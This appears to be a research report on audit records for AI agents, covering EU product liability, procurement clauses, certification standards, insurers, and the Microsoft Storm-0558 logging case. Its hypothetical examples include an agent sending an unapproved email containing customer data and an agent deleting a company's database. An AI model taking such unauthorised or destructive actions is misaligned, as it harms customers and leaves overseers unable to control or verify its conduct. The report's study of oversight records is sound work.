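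Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) attributes the $243 million verdict mainly to arguments about Autopilot's design, such as Tesla's failure to restrict it to suitable roads. It discusses the deleted data in connection with the punitive damages, but nobody can tell how much the data affected the jury's decision. The case still shows how much a plaintiff can depend on a record that only the other side holds. These plaintiffs got a second copy by recovering a chip from the car, but someone harmed by an agent that runs on a company's servers has no equivalent.

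### What changes in the EU on December 9

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It applies to products first sold or used in the EU after December 8, 2026, while earlier products remain under the old rules.

Suppose a company sells patients an agent that orders their medicines, and one patient falls ill after receiving the wrong dose. The claim could go as follows:

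1. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the prescription and the delivery note.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate.
3. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
4. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the illness, provided that the illness is typical of such a defect.
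5. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

If a manufacturer never recorded what its agent did, there is no record for the patient to demand, so the third step may not apply. But the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The manufacturer could try to rebut that presumption, but it would have little evidence without a record of the run. A missing record is therefore a greater risk for the manufacturer than it would be under Rule 37(e) alone. It is not yet clear how national courts will treat records that never existed.

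The Directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. If Customer 4417 lost money because the email disclosed an account number, the Directive wouldn't cover the loss. A company whose agent deleted its product database would have no claim either.

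ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes a similar point about JPMorgan, which makes the client bear the losses from its AI agent. The Directive doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. For the harm it does cover, a manufacturer can't use a contract to avoid liability to the injured person.

The rules apply mainly to companies that make agents, import them or sell them under their own brand. A company that builds an agent for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, but one that uses another company's agent without substantially modifying it generally isn't liable under the Directive.

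The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies that make or use high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence about those systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for a new law. By late October 2026, centrist parties in the Parliament were divided over whether to revive AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

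### Who has a reason to keep the record?

A provider that sells agents in the EU now has good reason to want a record of each run that could cause physical harm, but it may not have access to that record. Claude Code, for example, sends its telemetry to a system that the customer controls. The Directive's disclosure rule doesn't apply to a customer that isn't a defendant, so the injured person has to rely on national law to get the data. A provider could ask its customers, by contract, to keep certain records and share them after an incident. In the US, the provider's lawyers might still prefer that no one record the text.

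For a deployer using someone else's agent, the GDPR matters more than the Product Liability Directive. Customer 4417 could claim compensation under the GDPR for the disclosure of personal data. If the company's handling of the data broke the law and caused harm, the company escapes liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible. A record of the approval and the filter's decision might not be enough to prove that, but proving it without a record would be even harder. The law therefore gives this company reasons to keep records of approvals and rule checks for years, but message text only briefly.

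The person harmed usually benefits from a fuller record, as long as it doesn't leak, but can't make a company create one in advance. In the EU, people can ask a company for the data it holds about them without going to court. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that this right covers the dates and purposes of searches of a customer's data. It doesn't normally cover the names of the employees who made them, unless the person needs those names to exercise their rights. By the same reasoning, customer 4417 could probably find out when the agent read their file and why, but not that Ortiz had set the task. If the company never logged the query, the request may produce nothing.

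## What do buyers, insurers and certifiers ask agent vendors to record?

Unlike the person an agent harms, a buyer can refuse to sign a contract until the vendor agrees to provide records. Government buyers and certifiers ask for logs but seldom list the fields they want, so a vendor can often meet the requirement without recording who approved an action.

### Do buyers want records or savings?

In January 2026 the research firm Futurum asked software decision-makers what they prioritize when they buy observability platforms. Futurum's *Enterprises Prioritize Agent Observability Before They’ve Deployed Agents* (2026) reports that 30.9% of the 139 respondents (43 people) chose agent observability and 30.2% (42 people) chose cost optimization. Futurum ranks cost optimization fifth and agent observability sixth, which contradicts its own percentages, but a difference of one person is too small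 for the order to matter.

These buyers don't seem to put cost ahead of visibility. Futurum's analyst, Mitch Ashley, reads the results as demand for evidence that would hold up in an audit. The percentages alone aren't enough to confirm that, because someone who only wanted to know why an agent was slow could also have chosen observability.

Half of Splunk's respondents had received surprise monitoring bills. In *The Landscape of Observability in 2026 Report*, a survey by Elastic, another vendor, the figure was 67%.

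### Where a purchase settles what the agent records

Most companies keep their purchasing terms private, but governments publish many of theirs. The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), memorandum M-25-22, guides US federal agencies through an AI purchase from the first list of requirements to the end of the contract. The right-hand column of the table below adds what the company in the email example could ask for at each stage.

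| Stage | What the budget office tells agencies to do | What a buyer could add to get an audit record |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Bring together staff from different fields, such as IT, security, privacy, law and budgeting | Have compliance staff list the fields that each rule needs |
| Demonstration | Watch the product work in conditions close to real use | Try to send one email with approval and one without, then ask for both records |
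| Request for offers | Ask for portable data and clear prices | Name the fields, the retention period and the export format |
| Contract | Secure the right to monitor performance and risk | Require the records and set a remedy for missing ones |
| End of contract | Agree on the format of any data and when access to it ends | Collect the records before the vendor deletes them |

The requirements stage matters most, because a buyer who hasn't worked out which fields rule E-4 requires can't ask a vendor for them. If the buyer notices after signing that fields are missing, the vendor may charge to add them or decline to do so.

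A company's auditors might catch the omission, because the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* tells them to confirm that procurement policies and contracts state the audit requirements for vendors. This check is most useful before the company signs the contract.

### Vendors give refunds for downtime

Standard agreements for cloud services usually promise a minimum level of uptime and refund part of the fee if the vendor misses it. A promise of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If a company pays $4,000 a month and the agreement refunds 10% for a missed target, the company would get $400 back after an hour's outage. The refund may be far less than the company lost, but it gives the vendor a reason to measure uptime carefully.

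A similar promise about records would have to state how many entries may be missing, how long the vendor keeps the rest and how the customer can export them. The usual 99.9% would be a weak standard. An agent that makes 200,000 tool calls a month could lose 200 entries without breaking the promise, and those might be the records of emails that nobody approved. A breach would also be harder to detect than an outage. The customer notices an outage when its own requests fail, but to discover a missing entry it has to compare the agent's log with an independent count, such as the one kept by its mail gateway.

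Some vendors describe their logs in product documentation. UiPath's *Auditing LLM interactions* covers a product that extracts data from documents. Administrators can see the text the product sent to a language model and the text that came back. Entries remain visible for 60 days, and customers can export them to keep them longer. These records are useful, but documentation is weaker than a contractual promise because the vendor may be free to change the product.

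### What the US government asks for

M-25-22 applies to contracts that federal agencies put out for offers from the end of September 2025. The contracts must let the agency "regularly monitor and evaluate" an AI system's performance, risks and effectiveness, for example every quarter. The budget office also wants agencies to compare a system's value with its running costs where feasible. M-25-22 doesn't require vendors to log anything. An agency could test the email agent every quarter and find its emails accurate, but still be unable to tell who approved a particular one.

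The memorandum binds agencies, not vendors. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that such instructions bind contractors only after the government changes its purchasing regulations.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, spent much of 2026 writing such a change. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came close to requiring an audit record. An agent would have had to "summarize intermediary steps from data input to data output", including actions, decision points, the choice of model and the sources used, and make the summary available in an audit trail.

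In the email run, that summary would probably have included the blocked first draft. But it wouldn't have had to name Ortiz or Chen, and the AI system would have written it about its own work. According to the law firm blog Alston Privacy, a commenter at a public session in July warned that requiring only summaries could create a false sense of security and asked for access to the full reasoning. The full reasoning would also have been the agent's own account, and it wouldn't have proved that Chen approved anything.

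The March draft also treated cost data and audit data differently. It classed logs as government data, which the contractor had to delete when the contract ended unless the government directed otherwise in writing. Token counts, performance metrics and processing times were not government data, provided they revealed nothing about the government's use of the system. If an agency forgot to export its logs, the contractor could have deleted them and kept the numbers it used for billing.

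The draft would have required contractors to keep relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident. Because the 90 days started at the incident rather than at its discovery, an agency that learned of a leak in the twelfth week would have had only about a week to ask for the logs. The draft's one specific financial penalty, liability for the cost of shutting a system down, applied to breaches of its rules on truthful and politically neutral output, not to missing logs.

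In June, GSA published a revised draft with stricter privacy rules. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) lists among the draft's requirements an audit log that tracks processing "without capturing or displaying actual government data." Government data included everything an agency put into the model or got back from it. The contractor's log could therefore show that the agent had handled an email, but not the text, and probably not the recipient. This would have kept the contractor's staff from reading citizens' data. However, nobody could have checked rule D-2, on account numbers, from that log, so the agency would have needed a fuller log of its own.

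GSA issued the final clause in the fall. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it took effect on October 19 as a class deviation, a departure from the agency's normal purchasing regulations. It remains in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. The changes Will describes concern matters such as scope, bias, open models and liability, but not what audit logs must contain.

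The clause binds a contractor once it is part of the contract, and it overrides the vendor's own terms where they conflict. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* confirms that the clause covers agents and describes two definitions that could cause disputes over logs. Commenters had asked GSA to exclude logs and metadata from government data, and the final clause excludes "technical system-level generated information" from the data a model produces. But GSA also defined "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how it works. A list of an agent's tool calls could arguably fit both definitions.

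Few private buyers have the government's power to override a vendor's terms. If GSA specified an approver field, vendors might add it for all their customers, but neither the March draft nor M-25-22 includes one.

### What European public buyers can copy

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) contain a more direct logging duty. The system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its life. The supplier keeps the logs until the contract ends and then hands them to the buyer. Real-time access is optional. GSA's March draft instead left agencies to export their logs before the contractor deleted them.

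The clauses require the supplier to keep only the logs under its control. If a product sends its telemetry straight to the customer's system, as Claude Code does, the customer has to store it. The clauses also leave fairly open which events to log. Logs must help identify situations that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to a substantial change in the system. A buyer could argue that an unapproved email containing customer data is such a situation, but a supplier could build a log that doesn't record approvals and argue that it complies.

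Other parts of the clauses refer to annexes where the parties set out details such as accuracy levels and transparency measures. The record-keeping article refers to no annex, so the buyer has no obvious place to specify fields such as approver, time of approval and recipient. Sanchez-Graells makes a broader version of this criticism in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, arguing that public buyers who hope for ready-made terms will be disappointed and that the annexes need a library of well-developed options.

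The EU's model clauses for AI procurement become binding only when a buyer includes them in a signed contract. The Commission calls them a working document that doesn't reflect its official position, and leaves full responsibility with anyone who uses them. The clauses come in a version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems, and both require automatic logging, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*. A public body buying an ordinary office agent could therefore use the lighter version to ask for logs.

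Private buyers can also borrow wording from the SCL AI Group's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), which include a section on record-keeping and automatically generated logs. The section is listed under the duties of providers of high-risk systems, so a company buying an agent that only writes emails might leave it out.

### What a certificate proves about logs

Many buyers ask for a certificate instead of writing their own logging terms. Certificates differ in what they cover, and a vendor can hold several without anyone having checked whether its agent records approvals.

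For a SOC 2 Type II report, an auditor examines whether a vendor's security controls worked over six to twelve months, according to *What is the AIUC-1 standard*, a page by Fini, which sells AI agents. That is stronger evidence than a check on a single day, but a vendor can protect its systems well and still sell an agent that keeps a poor record of its actions.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI, has a section on logging. Aviso Consultancy's *AI system recording of event logs* reproduces text from that section, under which AI systems should record events automatically. The logs "can include" the time of each use, the data the system worked on and any outputs outside its intended range. Because these items are suggestions, two certified companies may record quite different information.

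HITRUST, a certification body that began in health care, has a more specific requirement for AI systems. It lists details such as where a request came from, the exact output and the model version. These would help an investigator reconstruct what the model produced, but the record could still lack an approval given in another program.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logging. According to myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, which reproduces the requirement, a vendor must log the system's processes, actions and outputs "where permitted", and an assessor checks this every 12 months. The standard suggests the following evidence.

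| What the vendor must show | Typical evidence | Status | What the evidence could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system keeps logs | A screenshot of the code or settings, which may include sample entries | Core | Actions that the software never logs, or a setting that someone changes later |
| The logs are stored properly | A screenshot of retention periods and access controls | Core | A retention period too short for a late complaint |
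| Nobody can alter the logs unnoticed | A screenshot or document showing, for example, write-once storage | Supplemental | Everything, if the vendor leaves this part out |

The supplemental part, which is the most demanding, describes logs that an outsider can verify and in which gaps and reordering would be detectable. These properties are close to those Nian and colleagues require under evidence integrity, but a vendor can meet the core requirement without them. The requirement also calls for "appropriate" retention but sets no minimum.

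An assessor could learn more than from a screenshot by giving the agent a few known tasks and checking whether every step appears in the log. A company can run the same test itself.

AIUC-1 also involves quarterly retests, and Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest one because the certificate reflects only the yearly audit. He also recommends checking whether the vendor holds ISO/IEC 42001, since AIUC-1 covers the agent and the ISO standard covers the organization around it. Buyers should also check which agent the certificate names. Schellman, a firm that audits against AIUC-1, says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, so the others may not have been assessed.

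The vendor normally hires and pays the assessor for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001, much as companies pay their own financial auditors. Assessors have reputations to protect, but they also compete for clients who want a quick, inexpensive audit. Buyers exert influence mainly by choosing which certificates to demand. Zeltser considers this demand the clearest reason for a vendor to seek AIUC-1. If buyers ask only whether a vendor is certified, the vendor gains little by doing the supplemental part.

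The standard is also young. arc42's *AIUC-1* describes it as a commercial initiative driven by one small company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC was founded to combine standards and audits with insurance for AI agents, which would give it a financial interest in whether certified agents cause losses.

### Could insurers demand better records?

Insurers have pushed companies to adopt a security measure before. As ransomware losses grew around 2020, many cyber insurers began asking applicants whether they used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code on a phone. These insurers refused cover or charged more if an applicant didn't use it.

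A company could lose its policy over a wrong answer. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, a manufacturer, in federal court in Illinois after the company suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated in its application that it required multi-factor authentication for administrators. Travelers alleged that the company used it only to protect its firewall, not the server that the attackers entered. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed.

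The case shows how an insurer's question can become a requirement in practice without any new law. But it's unclear from this case how much insurers contributed to the spread of multi-factor authentication, because regulators and software companies were also promoting it.

An insurer could similarly ask whether an applicant can identify the person who approved each email its agent sends. But insurers have less to gain from that answer than from asking about multi-factor authentication, which prevents claims by blocking many attacks that begin with a stolen password. An audit record mostly helps after something has gone wrong, and it may show that the insurer has to pay. Insurers therefore have a clearer reason to ask about limits on an agent's actions, such as a cap on refunds, than about audit records.

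The question would also be harder to answer truthfully. A company can check fairly easily whether its administrators need a second proof of identity to log in. But to promise a complete record of its agents' actions, it would first have to identify all its agents, and many companies keep finding ones they didn't know they had.

AIUC favors assessing each use of an agent separately. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, it recommended a documented conclusion about each important or high-risk deployment of AI. This would suit audit records well, because an assessment of the deployment could show whether the company in the email example sends Chen's approvals to a separate log, which a certificate for the vendor's product can't do.

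Some insurers have excluded AI from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that would apply to claims arising from almost any use of AI, for policies that cover directors and professional services. An insurer that excludes these losses has little reason to ask how well a policyholder records its AI agents' actions.

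An exclusion could even leave a policyholder worse off for keeping good records. In the US, an insurer that relies on an exclusion generally has to prove that it applies. If an email disclosed a customer's account number and nobody could tell whether an employee or an agent had sent it, the insurer might have to pay. If a log showed that the agent had sent it, the insurer could use that log to deny the claim.

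## Why did Microsoft stop charging extra for key security logs?

In July 2023 Microsoft agreed to give customers on its standard business licenses a set of security logs that it had sold only with more expensive licenses. About a week earlier, it had disclosed a breach that a premium customer had spotted in those logs and that standard customers could not have seen. US officials had been pressing Microsoft about the charge since 2021, but before the agreement it had offered them only a free trial and discounts. This makes the case a good test of what makes a vendor change its defaults.

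### What the standard license left out

Microsoft (2021) described its two levels of logging in written answers to Congress. The basic level recorded more than 400 kinds of event and kept the entries for 90 days. The advanced level kept the main records for a year, or for ten years with an add-on. For government customers, it also recorded when someone opened or sent an email.

A customer with basic logging could therefore look up hundreds of types of actions, but not who had read a mailbox. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Time to Review Mailbox Auditing Configurations* (2023) says the email-access log was Microsoft's first premium log, launched "in an attempt to monetize auditing."

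Basic logging came with the E3 license and advanced logging with E5 (G3 and G5 for government). Recent price lists show E3 without Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, at $30.45 per user per month and the equivalent E5 at $51.45, though 2023 prices may have been different. At a difference of $21, an organization with 10,000 employees would pay about $2.5 million a year more for E5. E5 also includes many other features, and government customers could get advanced logging through a smaller add-on to G3.

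### How Storm-0558 got in

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. The fullest account of its 2023 intrusion is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts that investigated major cyberattacks.

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft issues a token, a digital pass that it signs with a secret key. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had planned to retire in 2021. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, such as Hotmail, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work for business accounts too, so the group could forge a token for almost any mailbox without knowing a password.

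From May 2023, the group read email at 22 organizations and in 503 personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. It also got into the mailboxes of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China.

### Why the State Department noticed

The State Department had bought G5 licenses, so it had the email-access log. Each log entry includes an ID for the program that opened the email. State's security staff had worked out which programs normally opened mailboxes and written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when any other program did. On June 16, 2023, the rule raised several alerts. It had given false alarms before and the activity could have been innocent, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

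*Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), by the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), states that the agencies knew of no log other than the email-access log that would have revealed the intrusion. CISA later imitated the attack and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in that log if the customer had it.

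The Commerce Department didn't have premium logging, and learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on June 23. Microsoft then turned on premium logging for the department, but this recorded only activity from then on. Microsoft couldn't supply the earlier entries because it had never collected them, just as nobody could recover Chen's approval if the company's software had never stored it. Microsoft first reported that the intruders had taken Commerce's data on June 21, but logs it provided later showed that they had been in since June 6. British investigators couldn't verify what Microsoft told them about earlier activity because the UK victims also lacked the premium logs.

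Microsoft itself lacked the logs to establish how or when Storm-0558 stole the key. In September 2023 it blamed a file saved during a software crash, but it later admitted it had never found such a file containing the key.

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of errors at Microsoft. Better customer logs could have helped more victims discover the intrusion and measure the damage, though they wouldn't have stopped the theft of the key. Some cloud companies charged extra for detailed security logs, and the Board wrote that "this course of business should stop." It recommended a minimum standard that would require cloud companies to log every access to a customer's business data, including their own access, provide these logs to customers free, and keep them for at least six months.

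### From a free trial to a free log

The dispute over charges began with SolarWinds, a hacking campaign discovered in late 2020 that compromised nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies. At a hearing in February 2021, Representative Jim Langevin challenged Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about charging for logs that Langevin thought should be standard. That April, Microsoft offered federal customers a one-year free trial of advanced logging. In February 2022 it announced discounts, according to Nextgov's *Security Specialists* (2022).

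AJ Grotto, a cybersecurity policy researcher at Stanford University, told Nextgov that agencies would find it hard to refuse the trial and just as hard to cancel the service afterward, since canceling would mean choosing less security. On this view, the trial was more likely to create paying customers than to end the charge.

CISA was also holding talks with Microsoft about which logs should be free. When Microsoft announced the change on July 19, 2023, CISA described it as the result of work "over the past year", so the talks had started well before the breach. On July 12, the day after Microsoft disclosed the intrusion, a senior CISA official had told reporters to expect an announcement soon, Federal News Network reported.

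Microsoft had planned to start providing the logs that September, but most customers waited much longer. A group of federal agencies tested them for six months. In February 2024, CISA announced that all agencies using Purview Audit, Microsoft's logging product, would get them regardless of license. In a notice, Microsoft scheduled a preview for other standard customers between March and June 2024 and the full release between late June and mid-September. Some commercial customers may have waited more than a year after Microsoft's original announcement.

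Longer retention arrived sooner. Microsoft began extending it in October 2023, in the same update that set out what premium customers would keep.

| | Standard before the change | Standard after the change | Premium after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of emails opened and sent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Record of Teams messages read and sent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Default retention | 90 days | 180 days | One year |
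| Longest retention with Microsoft | 90 days | 180 days | Ten years, with an add-on |
| Export to other software | Standard speed | Standard speed | Faster |

Microsoft had stopped charging for the existence of the most important entries, but it still charged to keep them longer and retrieve them faster.

### What changed Microsoft's mind?

Microsoft probably wouldn't have dropped the fee when it did without the 2023 breach, but an earlier serious breach hadn't been enough. SolarWinds also hit federal agencies and led to complaints about logging fees, and Microsoft responded with a free trial. Unlike SolarWinds, the 2023 breach allowed a direct comparison between two government departments, because State had the log and caught the intruders, while Commerce didn't have it and had to be told. The intruders had also used Microsoft's own key, so Microsoft had been charging customers for logs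 they needed to detect a failure of its own security.

Microsoft gave in after days of withering criticism, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Several victims said publicly that they couldn't have detected the attack without premium logs, according to The Record's *CISA Microsoft expands access to logging tools after data breach*. SC Media's *Microsoft backtracks security logging is now free* reports that Senator Ron Wyden compared the charge to "selling a car and then charging extra for seatbelts and airbags".

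But publicity can't fully explain the change, because CISA was already expecting an announcement one day after the story broke. Microsoft still might not have made the change without the breach. The company and the government had known about the intrusion since mid-June, so it could have influenced their private talks for almost a month before the public heard of it.

The government was a very large customer, but it depended on Microsoft. Nextgov cites an estimate that Microsoft held 85% of the government market for its products, so a threat to leave would not have been very credible. Agencies also had a reason to buy the premium version, because M-21-31, a 2021 White House memorandum, required them to keep detailed logs. The government's influence seems to have come more from its hearings and CISA's investigations than from its buying power. CISA had learned from those investigations which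 logs mattered most. If Microsoft had only wanted to satisfy federal agencies, it could have given the logs to them alone, as it had with the trial.

The change was also cheap for Microsoft. In reply to a reader, Office 365 for IT Pros estimated that the email-access log produces 30 to 40 entries per user per working day. For 10,000 employees, that is roughly 90 million entries a year, or about 180 GB if each entry took up 2 KB. At the illustrative prices used earlier for agent transcripts, taking in this data and keeping it for six months would cost little more than $100 a year. Even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would be under half a percent of the $2.5 million difference in license fees.

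Microsoft has to pay not only to store the log entries but also to process them and make them searchable. In a post quoted by SC Media, a Microsoft specialist wrote that the company would release the logs in phases to monitor capacity. The larger risk was probably lost sales, if customers had been paying for E5 mainly to get the logs. Microsoft limited that risk by keeping long retention and the other premium features in E5.

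Microsoft most likely stopped charging because the talks with CISA settled which logs to release, the breach and the criticism made further delay embarrassing, and the low cost made it easy to include everyone. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell how much each reason mattered.

Vendors that reserve agent transcripts for their top plans could face the same pressure, but that may require two customers to suffer the same failure and only the one with transcripts to discover it. Their experiences would also have to become public, and companies have less reason than government departments to reveal what their agents did.

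### Should audit logs ever cost extra?

CISA's Secure by Design guidance, first published in 2023 before the breach became public, asks software makers to take more responsibility for their customers' security. It calls on them to provide "high-quality audit logs to customers at no extra charge or additional configuration."

The argument is partly about customer behavior. The senior CISA official told Federal News Network that most organizations using Microsoft 365 or similar products weren't paying for premium logging. Customers have to decide whether to buy the logs before they know if they'll need them, and many guess wrong or never consider the question. They don't have to make that decision if the vendor includes the logs for everyone.

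One objection is that free logs still cost the vendor money, and it may raise its basic price to cover them. Customers who never open a log would then help pay for those who do. This objection is strongest for logs that are expensive to produce, and weak for an email-access log if the estimate above is even roughly correct. Wyden's comparison with seatbelts also has a weakness, because a log, unlike a seatbelt someone is wearing, gives no protection until somebody reads it.

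In May 2024, CISA turned its guidance into a voluntary pledge. The 68 initial signatories included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google. One of the pledge's seven goals was to show, within a year, a measurable increase in customers' ability to gather evidence of intrusions. A company could meet this goal without making any log free, for example by improving the logs in an expensive plan. Signatories reported on their own progress, and there seems to be no independent count of how many dropped a charge. Microsoft's change can't be credited to the pledge, because the company had announced it ten months earlier.

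### Amazon switched its logs on without a scandal

CloudTrail, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), records what people and programs do in a customer's cloud account. Until August 2017, customers had to set it up before they could see any activity. AWS (2017) then gave every customer a searchable history of the past seven days without any setup. AWS (2017) extended this to 90 days in December. The history had previously covered only changes, but AWS (2018) added events in which someone just viewed a list or a setting.

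Amazon made these changes without a breach or congressional hearing comparable to Microsoft's. One likely reason is that the logs also helped Amazon's own staff. According to AWS's *New*, the blog post that announced the 2017 default, when customers needed help with a problem, Amazon's technical staff would usually tell them to enable CloudTrail so that the staff could see what was going on. Having the log already running made their work easier, so Amazon benefited every time a customer asked for help.

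But the default history mainly covered account management. It could show who had created or deleted a storage area, but not who had read a file inside it. Amazon calls reading a file a data event, and customers still had to turn on logging for data events and choose where to keep the logs. They also had to set up their own storage to keep any entries beyond 90 days.

The missing entries were similar to the ones Microsoft had been selling. In both cases, the standard log recorded many administrative actions but not who had read the customer's data. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted in 2024 that cloud companies in general still didn't offer logs of such access for all types of critical business data.

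Amazon's decision shows that a vendor may switch on a log without outside pressure if the log also helps the vendor. A vendor with that incentive will first record what helps engineers fix a broken service, such as an AI agent's token counts and error traces. It has less reason to record who approved an email, because that rarely helps it fix anything.

### Did customers use the free logs?

There seem to be no published figures on how many of Microsoft's or Amazon's customers looked at the logs once they had them. The Board heard that before the change, few of the organizations that could analyze the email-access log did so in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to because it contains so many entries. The State Department's alerts drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access.

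Some customers also had to do extra work to get the new entries. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Finally Delivers Promised Audit Events to Purview Audit Standard Tenants* (2024) reports that Microsoft didn't add them to mailboxes whose logging settings an administrator had customized. Administrators had to update those mailboxes by hand or with a script. Records of what people searched for in email and shared files were also off until the customer enabled them, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities*. This fell short of CISA's standard of no additional configuration.

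Free logs can also raise a customer's other bills, because many companies copy their logs into a separate security product that charges by volume. A reader of Office 365 for IT Pros warned that the email-access log could lead to an unexpected charge.

To make the logs easier to use, CISA and Microsoft published a guide for federal agencies with ready-made searches for signs of an attack, which may help security teams that have time to run them. For other organizations, the main benefit of the logs is probably that they can look back after someone else raises the alarm, as Microsoft did for Commerce. They can do that without an alert like Big Yellow Taxi, as long as their logs go back far enough.

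How long logs are kept limits how much customers can find. After the breach, Microsoft advised customers to check their logs from April 2021 to June 2023, according to Wes Miller, an analyst quoted in Foley (2023), *Microsoft to broaden access to cloud security logs following China e-mail hack*. In September 2023, when Miller was writing, a standard customer could look back only to June, after the intrusion had begun. The new 180-day default would have reached back to March and covered the whole intrusion. But even premium customers with the usual one-year retention could look back only to September 2022, about 17 months after the start of the period Microsoft had advised them to check.

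## What happened when agencies and industries were required to keep logs?

When a rule made manufacturers build a log into a product, almost every user had one. When each organization had to set up its own logging, many still didn't meet the requirements years after the deadline. In both cases, logs often went unread. This evidence comes from four mandates, which covered US federal agencies, businesses that take payment cards, US hospitals and US truck drivers. None concerned AI agents, but all required people to record actions they had often recorded poorly or not at all.

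A mandate can work at one stage and fail at the next. In the email example, the company could store Chen's approvals but let an administrator edit them. It could prevent edits but never check whether any approvals were missing. Or it could find missing approvals every month and still let the agent keep running.

### Federal agencies had two years to log nearly everything

After the SolarWinds hacking campaign, the White House budget office told agencies to log far more of what happened on their systems. Memorandum M-21-31, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), set out the rules. Where applicable, each log entry had to include an accurate time, device and session identifiers, and the source and destination network addresses. Agencies had to include the username and the command only "where appropriate."

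Even the lowest passing level required protection against tampering. Agencies had to restrict who could change log files, check closed files against stored fingerprints, and alert staff if logging stopped unexpectedly.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted how many of the 23 largest civilian agencies had reached each level by the final deadline. The results are in its 2023 report, *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements*.

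| Level | What the agency logged | Deadline | Agencies at this level in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not effective (0) | Not all of the most critical events | None | 17 |
| Basic (1) | The most critical events | August 27, 2022 | 3 |
| Intermediate (2) | Also events of intermediate importance | February 27, 2023 | 0 |
| Advanced (3) | Events at every level of importance | August 27, 2023 | 3 |

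Most of these agencies were closer to complying than the count suggests. An agency passed a level only if all its systems did, which officials called "all or nothing." One agency had completed 98% of the requirements for the Basic level and still counted as a zero.

The obstacles were mostly practical. Officials at 17 agencies cited a lack of money or other resources, and 17 agencies needed more storage. Twelve had trouble with old or complicated technology, and eight were short of staff. One agency estimated that it would need more than nine years unless it got money for contractors.

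Another agency collected about 7 terabytes of logs a day and would have had to collect 70. At the illustrative prices used earlier for agent transcripts, taking in the larger volume and keeping a year of it would raise the annual cost from about $1.9 million to about $18.9 million. Storage cost is a much better excuse for an agency that has to log almost everything than it was for missing agent records.

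Some of the required data was also unlikely to be useful. Agencies had to keep full copies of their network traffic for 72 hours. Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) pointed out that an agency would rarely discover a breach that quickly, so the copies might not justify their cost. CISA advised agencies to start with their most valuable systems.

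The results at the three agencies that reached the top level don't show that the mandate worked either. Officials at two of them, the Department of Agriculture and the Small Business Administration, credited work that began before the mandate. The third, the National Science Foundation, credited close coordination with its log software supplier and better licenses.

### A failing agency that caught the intruders

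The levels were a poor guide to whether an agency could use its logs. In August 2023, the State and Commerce Departments were both at level 0, although State had detected the Storm-0558 intruders two months earlier and Commerce hadn't. Under M-21-31, State's email-access log couldn't raise its level unless every other required log was in order.

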